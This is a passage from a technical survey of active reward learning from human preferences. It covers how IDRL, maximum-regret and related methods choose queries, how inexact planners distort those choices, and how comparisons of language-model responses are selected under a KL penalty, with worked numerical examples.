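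If five draws all miss the lawn route, the robot compares only the wet and dry routes. It asks about puddles and learns that the penalty is 8 points. It then knows that the dry route beats the wet one by 10 points, so no uncertainty remains within the candidate set. But the lawn route, which is outside the set, still has a 20% chance of being the best of the three by 3 points.

IDRL plans again using the average reward to find its final policy, so that policy can come from outside the candidate set. Here the average lawn penalty is 5 points, so the lawn route loses 11 points on average and the robot takes the dry one. If the low lawn penalty had a probability of 60%, the lawn route would lose 9 points on average, and the robot would take it even though it was never a candidate. Leaving the lawn route out of the set affects the final choice only because the robot never asks about the lawn.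 With an algorithm like RAGE, which has to return a member of its set, the robot could not choose the lawn route.

Drawing new candidates after each answer gives the robot another chance to find the lawn route. Once it knows about the puddles, each draw has a 20% chance of producing that route, so five draws miss it 33% of the time. When they do, all five candidates are the dry route, so their returns don't differ, every question gets the same score, and the robot has no reason to ask about the lawn.

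Exact copies are less common when actions are continuous, but near-copies still use up places in the set. Five candidates form ten pairs, but if three of the five behave almost identically, those pairs give only three substantially different comparisons. Tung and colleagues' method, CRED, reduces this problem by drawing many weight vectors and planning only for a subset that point in very different directions. This saves computation, but very different weights can still share a best path. Comparing the visitation vectors would detect such copies, but the robot would first have to plan for every draw.

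More draws help much less when the posterior is overconfident. If the learner gives a group of policies a probability of 0.1% when the evidence supports 10%, even 200 draws will probably include none of them. The learner is then unlikely to ask the questions that would expose its mistake. This is a particular risk for the neural-network version of IDRL, whose posterior leaves out uncertainty about the features.

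### The price of fresh candidates

In their corridor tasks, Lindner and colleagues measured how much replacing the candidate policies helps. The learner always asked 20 questions, but it drew new candidates between one and 20 times. The table gives the final regret.

| Times the learner drew candidates | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 ± 0.8 | 2.2 ± 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.8 ± 0.7 | 5 ± 1 |
| 2 | 5.1 ± 0.6 | 8 ± 1 |
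| 1 | 7.6 ± 0.8 | 12 ± 1 |

Using a single set of candidate policies, instead of updating them as the robot learned, made regret about three times as high for the Swimmer and more than five times as high for the Ant. Random questions gave even higher regret, 11.8 for the Swimmer and 15 for the Ant, but the gap for the Ant was only about twice its standard error. Much of IDRL's advantage in the corridor therefore came from updating the candidates.

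Drawing new candidates after every answer took about 40 hours for either robot. Using a single set reduced this to about 20 hours for the Swimmer and 10 for the Ant, while the baselines took only two to three hours. Lindner and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the calculations for scoring questions in step 2. If the extra time is proportional to the number of updates, four updates would take about 23 hours for the Swimmer and 15 for the Ant. That would be a good compromise for the Swimmer, whose regret barely changed, but a worse one for the Ant, whose regret more than doubled.

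Forty hours for 20 questions averages two hours per question, and Kaufmann and colleagues note that keeping a person waiting may be impractical when they are answering live. A designer could ask several questions between updates, but the later questions in each batch would use older candidates.

The smaller Gaussian-process tests were faster, taking under an hour for each gridworld experiment and under 24 hours for each Driver experiment on a single processor. The neural-network version took about 80 hours on one GPU, compared with 20 for the baselines, because it trained three candidate policies alongside the main one.

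When the total amount of training is fixed, more frequent updates leave fewer training steps for each new reward function. Each candidate in the neural-network version trains for 10 million steps in total, so 1,000 updates would leave 10,000 steps per reward function. In the tuning runs on HalfCheetah, 100 updates worked best.

### Where the questions come from

In a small gridworld, the query pool can contain every state or every pair of states. In larger environments, the learner must generate behavior to ask about. Lindner and colleagues used clips from the current best policy, the candidate policies, and a fixed exploration policy.

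Clips from the current policy can leave out what the learner needs to know. Suppose the robot on the food map currently takes the apple route, and its beliefs about the apple's and the corn's rewards are independent, each with variance 1. The difference in return between the two routes then has variance 2. If every clip shows the apple route, the robot can learn the apple's reward perfectly, but the variance of the difference can't fall below 1 because the robot never asks about the corn. Using clips from both candidate routes would let it reduce the remaining variance.

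This may be why removing the candidates' clips usually hurt the neural-network version of IDRL, although it helped on Swimmer.

In the corridor tasks, the exploration policy let the learner ask about places its own policies had not yet reached. This works when a designer knows how to get the robot everywhere that matters, which is easy in a corridor but may be hard in other environments.

### Asking about what the agent does now

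Many reinforcement-learning algorithms store past experience in a replay buffer and reuse it for training. If the learner also draws its questions from this buffer, it can ask about behavior the agent has abandoned. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this explains why elaborate rules for choosing questions often do little better than choosing at random.

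In one example, an agent had to cross a square field to a goal, learning from only eight comparisons of five-step clips. Random selection and selection by reward-model disagreement both tended to pick clips from places the current policy rarely visited. Choosing recent clips led to faster learning.

The QPA method picks clips at random from the agent's latest trajectories, usually the last ten. It has no acquisition rule in the usual sense, since it doesn't estimate how informative a question is. The learner cuts each clip into shorter pieces to get more training examples for the reward model, and policy training takes half its data from the same recent trajectories.

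Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Suppose the average reward error over the current policy's visits is at most ε, and the error in estimating that policy's value from the learned reward is at most α. The total error in the value estimate is then at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can increase the value error by as much as 1 point. The bound shows why accuracy matters most where the agent goes, but it applies only to the current policy, so a robot could know the apple route's return exactly and still not know whether the corn route is better.

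IDRL would ask about both routes, while QPA relies on the agent to try the corn route by itself. The underlying training algorithm encourages some randomness in the agent's actions, and performance fell when Hu and colleagues removed this encouragement.

They compared QPA with PEBBLE, a widely used method for learning from comparisons, and SURF, which extends PEBBLE by letting the reward model label extra clips when it is confident. Both choose clips on which several reward models disagree. Simulated people answered the questions. The table shows some of the final scores over five runs, with standard deviations. The first three rows are returns and the last two are success rates in percent.

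| Task and number of comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker walk, 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 ± 22 |
| Cheetah run, 100 | 521 ± 162 | 462 ± 168 | 653 ± 109 | 812 ± 60 |
| Quadruped walk, 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 ± 20 |
| Drawer open, 3,000 | 58 ± 41 | 47 ± 43 | 65 ± 43 | 92 ± 17 |
| Door open, 3,000 | 80 ± 40 | 50 ± 42 | 84 ± 15 | 100 ± 0 |

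QPA had the highest average of the three preference-learning methods on every task, but the runs varied so much that its small leads on the last two tasks mean little. These results also reflect QPA's changes to training, so the best evidence for the query pool itself is a separate test in which Hu and colleagues changed only where PEBBLE's questions came from. Using recent clips clearly improved performance on the three walking and running tasks they tried.

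In another test, Hu and colleagues took 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole replay buffer, and performance fell. This is evidence against asking about old behavior, which mostly comes from earlier, less capable policies. It does not show that learners should ask only about the current policy, because the test did not include questions about candidates like IDRL's, which are meant to be good policies under rewards that are still plausible.

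Reducing the pool from the ten most recent trajectories to five did not always help. Hu and colleagues suggest that clips from such a small pool may be too similar to make informative comparisons. On one task, Quadruped run, QPA with a pool of 50 trajectories did not improve on the existing methods.

### Later tests of recent questions

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, replace recency with a more direct measure. For each stored trajectory, they add up the log probabilities that the current policy would take the same actions:

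O(τ) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

The learner samples only trajectories with above-average scores and is more likely to choose those with higher scores. An old trajectory can therefore still be used in a question if it resembles what the agent would do now. From clips of the sampled trajectories, the learner selects comparisons on which its reward models disagree, then filters out similar questions.

DUO generally performed best across seven simulated tasks against baselines that included QPA. QPA was slightly ahead on Cheetah run, and on Quadruped walk when the simulated person sometimes gave wrong answers. All the methods reached similar final performance on Door open. Removing any of DUO's three criteria hurt performance, so staying close to the current policy helped but produced only part of the gain.

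QPA did less well in *SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025), where its average success rate over six robot-arm tasks was 53%, the same as PEBBLE's. The gap between the two methods varied widely by task. QPA reached 80% on Handle press, compared with 42% for PEBBLE, but only 26% on Window close, compared with 60%. On Door unlock, QPA scored 28% and PEBBLE 52%, whereas Hu and colleagues had found 80% and 74%. Differences in the number of comparisons or the training settings may explain this reversal, but it suggests that using recent clips does not reliably improve results by itself.

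Ni and colleagues' own method selects clips in which the robot arm visibly moves, and pairs clips that show movement in different directions. Adding it to PEBBLE raised the average success rate to 86%. The method also rewards the agent for exploring rarely visited states that resemble the ones people preferred, so the question rule accounts for only part of the gain. The rule is still sensible, because a clip of a motionless arm can be recent and uncertain but give a person little to judge.

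The length of the clips can matter more than which clips are compared. *LEMUR* (2026), which studies learning from several people with different preferences, reports only a modest gain from choosing the most uncertain comparisons out of a pool ten times larger than needed. Changing the clip length had a bigger effect with the same number of questions.

### Designing the environment too

All these pools are limited by what the environment allows. If every route to a delivery address crosses the same stretch of grass, no comparison of those routes can show how much the person dislikes grass. CRED addresses this by changing the environment in simulation before planning the paths. For example, it can replace the grass on one route with gravel. Tung and colleagues tested CRED in three simulated domains.

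CRED generates possible questions with two nested searches. The inner search finds the most informative pair of paths in a given environment. The outer search uses Bayesian optimization to search for the environment whose best pair is most informative. It fits a Gaussian process to the scores of the environments tried so far, then tries one whose predicted score is high or uncertain.

The simulations covered landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table, and delivering food through a street network, with ten simulated people in each. CRED's estimated rewards had correlations of 0.998, 0.979 and 0.906 with the true rewards. A baseline that compared noisy versions of the robot's current best policy leveled off at a correlation of about 0.6 and stopped producing useful questions after roughly eight rounds.

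The robot learned more slowly or less accurately with only half of CRED, either when the environment stayed fixed or when it changed but CRED used only the current policy's behavior. Choosing environments at random also did worse than searching for them, except on the delivery task, where random trajectories in random environments were competitive, partly because they didn't have to reach the goal and so covered more kinds of terrain. But people found those trajectories harder to judge.

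Each of the 25 people in the study answered six questions per task and condition. The median correlation with the intended reward was 0.97 on the table task, compared with 0.75 for random trajectories in random environments and 0.51 for the current-policy method. On the delivery task, the figures were 0.78, 0.57 and 0.38. The difference between 0.97 and 0.75 was not statistically significant. The researchers told participants which behavior to prefer, so the study tested whether the robot could recover a known goal rather than people's own preferences.

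These results measure the accuracy of the reward, not regret. CRED selects questions that give information about all the weights, so it can ask about choices the robot will never face, such as cherry versus pear on the original food map. A designer could instead use the same search to find questions that give information about the difference in return between two candidate policies. This would help when the original environment offers no good question about that difference.

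Computation would still be a problem, because each environment the outer search tries needs its own set of planned trajectories. Trying 20 environments with ten trajectories each would take 200 plans to produce one question.

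## What goes wrong when the planner is inexact

IDRL and maximum regret both treat the planner's output for a sampled reward as the best policy for that reward. In most sizable tasks, the planner is a search or training procedure that sometimes fails to find the best policy, and its errors can change which question the learner asks.

### From a bad plan to a wasted question

In IDRL, a planner error first changes a visitation vector. Suppose the robot on the food map has three candidates: the apple route, the corn route, and a botched corn route that misses the cherry. With the foods in the usual order, the apple route and the botched route differ by (1, 0, 1, −1). If the cherry's reward has variance 4 and the others have variance 1, as before, the difference in return between these two routes has variance 6, compared with 2 for the two correct routes. Step 1 therefore picks the apple route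 and the botched route. In step 2, with a noise variance of 0.25, rating the cherry gives 0.49 nats of information about this difference, and comparing the apple with the corn gives 0.18. So the robot asks about the cherry, although both correct routes collect it. It recovers on the next question, but another planner error could mislead it again.

The protection that Thompson sampling usually provides fails when the planner is inexact, because a policy from a failed planning run may not be the best one for any plausible reward. A single such policy can displace the useful pairs in step 1.

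Maximum regret has a related problem. Write G_j(π) for the return of policy π under reward j, and π_j* for the best policy under that reward. If the planner returns a policy π̂_j that falls short of the best by ε, the learner estimates the regret of any other policy π under reward j as

G_j(π̂_j) − G_j(π) = [G_j(π_j*) − G_j(π)] − ε

Every regret under reward j is therefore too low by ε. But the learner also evaluates π̂_j under the other rewards, where π̂_j may do much worse than π_j*, which can make the total too high.

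Suppose two rewards share one best path, worth 10 under each. The planner finds it for reward 2, but for reward 1 it returns a path worth 9 under reward 1 and 7 under reward 2. Leaving out the probabilities, the estimated symmetric regret is

(10 − 7) + (9 − 10) = 2

The true value is 0 because the same path is best under both rewards. The learner has the person compare two paths that differ only because the planner failed. The ratio version from the driving experiments has the same fault and gives a score of 0.3 − 0.11 = 0.19 instead of 0.

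The person would prefer the shared path under either reward. If the learner assumes a fixed 85% reliability, as the maximum-regret rule does, the answer leaves the relative probabilities of the two rewards unchanged. With only these two rewards in the sample, the robot would ask the same question until its budget ran out.

A more accurate planner may not reduce the error. If the failed path were worth 9.99 under reward 1 and 2 under reward 2, the planner would be only 0.01 short of the optimum, but the estimated symmetric regret would be 7.99. Even an exact planner could cause this error if two paths tied under reward 1 and it returned the one that is bad under reward 2.

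Planner errors can also make the robot skip a useful question. Suppose path A is worth 10 under reward 1 and 8 under reward 2, and path B is worth 8 and 10. The true symmetric regret is 4. If the planner returns B for both rewards, the estimate is 0, and the robot never asks which reward is right.

Rare planner failures matter more because the rule selects the pair with the highest score. If the planner fails on two of 200 weight vectors, only 397 of the 19,900 possible pairs, or 2%, contain a failed plan, but the rule will select one of those pairs if the failure inflates its score enough.

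### Tables of known paths

The shared-path example contains a negative term, 9 − 10. True regret is never negative, so a negative estimate proves that the planner missed a better path. The estimate also identifies that path, so the learner can switch to it.

The look-up table that Wilde and colleagues added to their Driver planner works this way. The planner, L-BFGS, improves a path in small steps and can settle on a poor one. Lindner and colleagues built a similar table from their candidate policies, each made up of five actions held for ten time steps apiece. In the shared-path example, a table containing the path for reward 2 would correct the plan for reward 1 and reduce the score to 0.

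The repair takes little computation. Checking 200 stored paths against 200 weight vectors takes 40,000 inner products and no new planning.

A table can't help if it doesn't contain a better path. Suppose the planner misses the shared path under both rewards. For reward 1, it returns a path worth 9 under reward 1 and 7 under reward 2. For reward 2, it returns a path worth 7 under reward 1 and 9 under reward 2. Each path beats the other under its own reward, so no regret is negative and the table changes nothing. The estimated symmetric regret is 4, but the true value is still 0.

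### Exact, approximate and partly trained planners

The experiments with IDRL and maximum regret used planners of very different quality.

| Task | Planner | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, Junction, gridworlds | Linear programming, or a list of every deterministic policy | Exact |
| Mobile | Search over a lattice of possible movements | Exact on the lattice |
| Driver | L-BFGS with a look-up table | Approximate |
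| Swimmer corridor | Random search over linear policies | Approximate |
| Ant corridor | Random search over ways to combine four pre-trained movements | Approximate |
| Eight MuJoCo tasks | Neural-network policies, briefly retrained for each new reward | Partly trained |

IDRL's largest gains came in the corridor, where the planner was inexact, so it doesn't need an exact one. Its results were least consistent when it used partly trained policies. This is weak evidence that planner error hurts performance, because the tasks also differ in their reward models and types of question.

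The kind of planning error probably matters as much as its size. A limit that applies to every plan, including the final one, need not create false differences between candidates. For example, if the robot can only ever use linear policies, it is sensible to compare linear candidates. Erratic failures are more harmful because luck in the search or in training can make two candidates differ.

Partly trained networks are prone to this. Each candidate trains only briefly on a new reward, so one may simply have learned to walk better than another. The published pseudocode for this version doesn't check whether one candidate beats another on the reward the other was trained on, although the check would need no extra training.

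Theoretical results for a different type of learner are somewhat reassuring. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) assumes a planner that comes within ε of the optimum with high probability. In each round, the basic algorithm draws a reward at random, plans for it, and asks a person to compare a trajectory from the new policy with one from the previous policy. When the goal is a good final policy, the planner's error adds at most 3ε to that policy's regret. In a version that tries to perform well throughout, the error adds at most 2Tε to the total regret over T rounds.

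With ε set to 1/√T, the planner has to come within 0.1 of the best return for 100 rounds and within 0.01 for 10,000, so asking more questions helps little unless planning also improves. The basic algorithm never searches for the pair with the largest apparent regret, so it can't pick a pair because planner errors make its regret look large. The bound does not carry over to maximum regret or IDRL, which do search for a pair that stands out.

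### Comparing rewards without planning

Ellis and colleagues object that maximum regret depends on an efficient way to find the optimal policy for any reward, and they note that IDRL similarly relies on a set of plausibly optimal policies. Their own rule can compare two rewards on a fixed set of trajectories. One of their metrics gives each trajectory τᵢ a share

ρᵢ = exp R(τᵢ) / Σₖ exp R(τₖ)

and measures the distance between the two rewards' lists of shares. The distance is 0 when the lists match and can be at most √2, or about 1.41.

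This removes the planner from the choice of questions, so a failed plan can't distort that choice. But the result depends on which trajectories are in the set. Suppose the set contains the two flawed paths from the look-up table example, worth (9, 7) and (7, 9), and the shared best path, worth (10, 10). The distance between the two rewards is then 0.32 rather than 0, because the metric also counts disagreement about the two flawed paths, which the robot should never take. Without the shared path, the distance rises to 1.08 and the rewards look almost opposite. Leaving out a good trajectory creates the same kind of false difference as a planner that fails to find it.

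Random sampling often misses the best behavior. With five actions and four steps, there are 625 action sequences. If only one is best, 200 random sequences will miss it 73% of the time, and a miss becomes much more likely as tasks get longer. On Mobile, Wilde and colleagues first ran reward information gain on a pool of random paths, but it performed so poorly that they switched to planned paths. Their test concerned the pool of questions rather than a metric for comparing rewards, but it shows how badly random paths can represent good behavior.

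A theorem about the EPIC distance, another of the metrics that Ellis and colleagues tried, makes the requirement precise. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proved that if two rewards R_A and R_B are a distance d apart, the optimal policy for R_B has a regret under R_A of at most

16 K ‖R_A‖ d / (1 − γ)

where ‖R_A‖ measures the size of the reward. K has to be large enough that, at every time step, neither optimal policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the sample. If the sample leaves out a transition that an optimal policy makes, no value of K is large enough and the guarantee disappears. Sampling every transition equally often on a 10 × 10 grid with five actions gives a K of at most 50,000. With γ = 0.9, that multiplies the distance by as much as 8 million, before counting the size of the reward.

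The objection still holds for tasks where planning is slow or unreliable. Ellis and colleagues' rule postpones planning, because a robot that has learned a reward still needs a policy. But the robot then needs one good plan instead of hundreds, and the designer can give that plan far more computation. When an exact planner is available, as on a small map, the designer has little reason not to use it to identify which behaviors matter. For cases between these two, a designer could build the comparison set from planned trajectories and compare them with each other under every sampled reward. This would still depend on the planner, but one failed plan would matter less.

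### A bad reward or a bad policy?

Planner error also makes results harder to interpret. Gleave and colleagues point out that when a policy trained on a learned reward earns a low return, either the reward is wrong or the training failed. Even when the return is high, a flaw in the reward may go unnoticed until the environment changes, as with the moved wall on the food map.

The benchmark can also be wrong when it is a trained policy, as in some of Lindner and colleagues' tests. If the best possible return is 10 and that policy reaches only 8, every measured regret is too low by 2. A learner with a perfect reward function could then have a measured regret of 1 if its training run reaches 7, or −1 if it reaches 9. Using the same benchmark for every acquisition rule cancels the benchmark's error when the rules are compared, and more runs average out random variation in training. Neither corrects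 the bias that arises if one rule tends to produce rewards that are easier to optimize.

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that it isn't clear how much such evaluations depend on the training algorithm, network, compute and other settings. The failures that McKinney and colleagues saw when they reused learned rewards to train new policies could also be more or less severe depending on the reward model's design and the trajectories in its training data.

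Zhou and Bıyık (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, compared several ways to represent uncertainty in a neural-network reward model. Their method learned preferences as well as or better than the others, with the same number of questions or fewer. But when they trained policies offline on the learned rewards, all the active methods led to similar returns, equal to or slightly below those from the true reward. The remaining reward errors may not have affected the best policy, or the offline training algorithm may have produced similar policies from rewards of different quality. Zhou and Bıyık used only one such algorithm, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

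Measures that need no planner can help. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues also scored their learners on how well they predicted new answers. This score doesn't require the true reward, but the researchers note that it is hard to interpret by itself. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes checking whether a reward ranks distributions of trajectories as a person would. Like the metrics of Ellis and colleagues, this check depends on which behaviors the experimenter includes.

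### The missing experiment

No study from 2022 to 2026 appears to have varied the planner's quality while keeping the rest of an active reward learner fixed. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used 30 steps of policy training per round in every experiment. Lindner and colleagues came closer by tuning how often IDRL updates its candidates, but more updates left less training for each one, so the plans' quality changed along with how up to date the candidates were. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* describes a related risk. Its learner constructs questions and optimizes the final policy using the same model of what each policy will achieve, so one error could affect both.

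The experiment would take little compute on the 10 × 10 gridworlds, where an exact solver gives the true optimum. The experimenter would degrade the planner that generates candidates, for example until its policies fall 1%, 5% and 20% short of the best return. The final policy would always come from the exact solver, so any increase in regret would have to come from worse questions. Using the exact solver to generate candidates and the degraded planner to compute the final policy would instead measure the regret caused by a poor final plan.

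The experiment should include random questions and reward information gain as controls, since neither needs a planner to choose questions from a fixed pool. IDRL and maximum regret should each run with and without a look-up table, using each of two planners, one that has the same limitation on every call and one that fails at random. Besides measuring regret, the experimenter could count how often the learner asks about a pair of rewards that share a best policy. The most useful result would be the planner error at which IDRL or maximum regret stops beating reward information gain, because designers could compare it with their own planner's error.

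## Choosing which language-model responses to compare

Reward learning for language models avoids part of the planning problem because developers usually treat each prompt as a separate one-step decision. The best policy for that decision has an exact formula, although making a model follow the formula takes training. The learner therefore mainly has to choose which two responses a person should compare.

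### The best policy near a reference model

The prompt x is the context, a complete response a is the action, and the policy π is the language model, which gives each response a probability π(a | x). If developers train only for a high learned reward, the model can drift toward responses that exploit the reward model's errors, as Liu and colleagues note. They therefore penalize it for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, usually the version that has learned to imitate human-written answers. For one prompt, the objective is

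J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β now sets the strength of the penalty, not an expert's reliability. The policy that maximizes J is

π*(a | x) = π_ref(a | x) exp(r(x, a)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. To check this, substitute π* into the definition of the Kullback-Leibler divergence and rearrange, which gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero only when π = π*.

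Suppose the reference model can give three responses to a prompt, and the best one is also the rarest:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.5 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 | under 0.001 |
| Adequate | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 | under 0.001 |
| Excellent | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 | over 0.999 |

With a strong penalty, the best policy still gives the vague response more than a quarter of the time, but developers tend to use weak penalties. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, cite a best β of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons. At β = 0.02, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies a response's odds against a rival by 148.

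Adding 5 points to all three rewards would multiply every exponential by the same factor, and Z(x) would cancel it. The same is true of any reward term that depends only on the prompt. For two responses a and b,

π*(a | x) / π*(b | x) = [π_ref(a | x) / π_ref(b | x)] exp((r(x, a) − r(x, b))/β)

so only differences between responses to the same prompt affect behavior. These are also all that comparisons can reveal. A learner that cannot tell whether a prompt's answers are all good or all bad is therefore missing nothing it needs for choosing among them.

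### Regret during training and afterward

The formula for J also implies that a policy π falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π ‖ π*), which is its regret. In the example with β = 1, the untrained reference model has a regret of 0.27 points.

Li and Yan add up this shortfall over all T rounds of training. This total, the cumulative regret, is a sensible measure when real users receive the responses, because every poor response affects a user. If paid raters make the comparisons before release, a poor response can be worth showing for what can be learned from the rater's answer, and only the final model's regret matters. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues analyze both measures in a setting without the KL penalty. For each comparison, their cumulative regret counts the average loss of the two policies that generated it.

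Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, distinguishes two further goals. The first is to give every response the right probability, and regret under J reaches zero only when the model does this. The second is to rank the best response first, which is enough for some systems that generate several responses and return the one that the reward model scores highest. Kang's "temperature-zero regret" is the reward lost by always giving the response that the learned reward ranks highest. If the learner in the example estimates that the excellent response is worth 1.5 points instead of 2, its temperature-zero regret is zero, but its regret under J is 0.025.

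The easier goal needs much less data. Kang proves that with a fixed set of n comparisons between reference-model responses, expected temperature-zero regret falls exponentially with n. Earlier bounds for regret under J fall in proportion to 1/n. Ignoring constants, cutting regret from 0.1 to 0.001 takes 100 times as many comparisons under the earlier bounds and three times as many under the new one.

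The proof assumes that the learner's class of possible rewards contains the true one and that, under every reward in the class, the best response beats all others by at least a fixed margin. The margin requirement is strong for language, where a good answer usually has many near-equivalent wordings. The theorem doesn't cover these near-ties, though they do little harm because choosing the second-best wording loses almost no reward.

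### Four responses and one comparison

Suppose a learner has four responses to one prompt and considers four reward functions equally likely:

| Response | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| D | −2 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

Either A or B is best, but the learner doesn't know which. It also doesn't know whether C is better than D, but both are worse than A and B in every case.

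*Double Thompson sampling* draws two reward functions from a posterior, or from a set of reward models that stands in for one, and compares the best response under each. It therefore considers only responses that could be best. Here the two draws give different best responses half the time, and the learner then compares A with B. If both draws give the same best response, the learner needs another draw or some other way to pick the second response.

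The *most-uncertain-pair* rule applies the earlier idea of reward-model disagreement to responses. It picks the pair whose predicted preference varies most. The predicted chance that a person prefers C to D is either 95% or 5%, a variance of 0.205. For A and B it is either 73% or 27%, a variance of 0.053, so the rule picks C and D. Like reward information gain, the rule is designed to learn the whole reward, and it gives a pair of identical responses a score of zero.

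Comparing C with D can still be useful under the KL penalty, because the optimal policy gives every response some probability. If β = 1 and the reference model gives all four responses equally often, the optimal policy under reward 1 would give C 9% of the time. At β = 0.1, it would give C about two times in a billion.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of both rules and several others. It represents uncertainty about each response's reward as an interval, the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The highest plausible chance that a beats b comes from the top of a's interval and the bottom of b's, and the lowest comes from the bottom of a's and the top of b's. The table applies the paper's rules to the example, with intervals of plus or minus one standard deviation.

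| Rule | How it picks the pair | Pair in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Infomax | Largest gap between the highest and lowest plausible preference | C and D |
| MaxMinLCB | The response with the best worst case, and its most dangerous rival | A and B |
| DeltaUCB | Highest plausible preference for one response over the other | A or B with C or D |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | Best response under one draw, worst under another | A or B with C or D |

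The last two rules select responses that differ greatly in quality, even if the learner can already predict the result of the comparison. They are not designed to find the best response or to learn the whole reward.

Separate intervals ignore how two rewards vary together. Suppose two responses are both worth 0 under one reward function and both worth 4 under another. Their difference is certainly zero, so the variance of the predicted preference is zero. Yet each interval runs from 0 to 4, so the plausible preference appears to range from 2% to 98%. Infomax would score this useless comparison at 0.96, higher than C with D. All the uncertainty comes from a term that depends only on the prompt. That term doesn't affect the policy, and no comparison can resolve it.

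### When optimism picks the wrong opponent

Optimistic exploration is a standard approach in reinforcement learning. The learner acts as if the most favorable reward function that still fits its data were true, so it tries responses that could be best and finds out whether they are. To do this, it needs a way to tell which reward functions still fit the data.

With comparisons, "most favorable" is ambiguous because the learner could add a constant to every reward without changing the fit. Recent algorithms remove the ambiguity by measuring rewards relative to a *calibration policy*, π_cal. After each comparison, an algorithm called VPO chooses the reward function that maximizes

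log-likelihood of the answers + α × max over π of { E_π[r] − E_cal[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

It then computes the best policy for that reward, samples two responses from it, and asks a person to compare them.

Li and Yan object that this comparison addresses the wrong uncertainty. The optimistic term favors responses that might be much better than the calibration policy's. Comparing two of those responses shows which is better, but not whether either beats the calibration policy.

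Their first counterexample has three responses: X, worth 1 point, and Y and Z, worth 0. The reference model gives all three equally often, and the calibration policy gives X most of the time. There is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison doesn't include X. In that case, the data don't rule out a very low reward for X. A low reward for X makes every other policy look better relative to the calibration policy, so a learner that is optimistic about Y and Z will give X a low estimate. The next policy then almost never gives X, so the learner gets more comparisons of Y with Z, which don't correct its low estimate of X's reward.

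If r_max, the largest reward the learner considers possible, is 1 and β is 0.1, the probability of sampling X falls below 1 in 22,000. Li and Yan prove that, with a probability of at least 16%, VPO then loses at least half a point in each of about 11,000 rounds after the first. The delay grows like exp(r_max/β), so weaker penalties make it far longer.

One fix is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the calibration policy. Li and Yan interpret two other algorithms, XPO and SELM, as doing this with the reference model as the calibration policy. But if the reference model is poor, the current policy's response nearly always wins. Suppose the reference model gives response X 99.8% of the time and responses Y and Z 0.1% of the time each, where X is worth 0, Y is worth 10 and Z is worth 8. A person almost always prefers Y to X and Z to X, so the answers hardly help the learner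 tell Y from Z. The proven loss in this example is modest, at least 0.01 points per round with a probability of at least 1/64, but it can last for up to 1,000 rounds.

Li and Yan's own algorithm uses its current policy as the calibration policy and updates it every round:

1. Sample one response from the previous policy and one from the current policy, and ask a person to compare them.
2. Fit a reward that explains all the answers so far and is optimistic relative to the current policy.
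3. Compute the best policy for that reward, and repeat.

The comparison now tests the difference that made the new policy look attractive. In the first counterexample, suppose the current policy almost always gives Y and X is still untested. A reward that is optimistic relative to Y can assign X a high value because no answer contradicts it. The next policy then favors X, so the next comparison is probably between X and Y. IDRL also targets the difference in return between two promising policies, but it searches for the most informative question about that difference, while Li and Yan's learner samples one response from each policy.

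They prove that cumulative regret grows no faster than

(τ + κ^β T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × a polynomial in A, r_max and log T

where A is the number of possible responses. The numbers κ and τ describe how far the reference model is from human preferences. Whenever exp(r(a) − r(b)) is at least τ, so that people clearly prefer a to b, the reference model must not make b more than κ times as likely as a. The proof also assumes that people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model.

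Regret grows roughly as T^0.505 with β = 0.02 and as T^0.667 with β = 1. The earlier algorithms had a better rate, √T, but their bounds included a factor exponential in r_max/β. A poor reference model does little harm when the penalty is weak. With κ = 1,000, the factor κ^β is 1.15 at β = 0.02 and 1,000 at β = 1.

The theorem covers a single decision with no prompts, and at β = 0 the bound grows with the square of the number of responses. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so the bound is no use for estimating how many comparisons a real language model would need. The counterexamples are more valuable, because they show a mistake that any algorithm of this type could make. Li and Yan's case is theoretical, so experiments are needed to find out how often the mistake happens in practice.

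### When exploration comes for free

Other results suggest that the learner may not need optimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that fits the most likely reward, computes the best policy for it, and compares a response from that policy with one from the reference model. The learner doesn't estimate uncertainty, yet its cumulative regret under J grows only as log T. This matches the rate in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025), whose algorithms use optimism.

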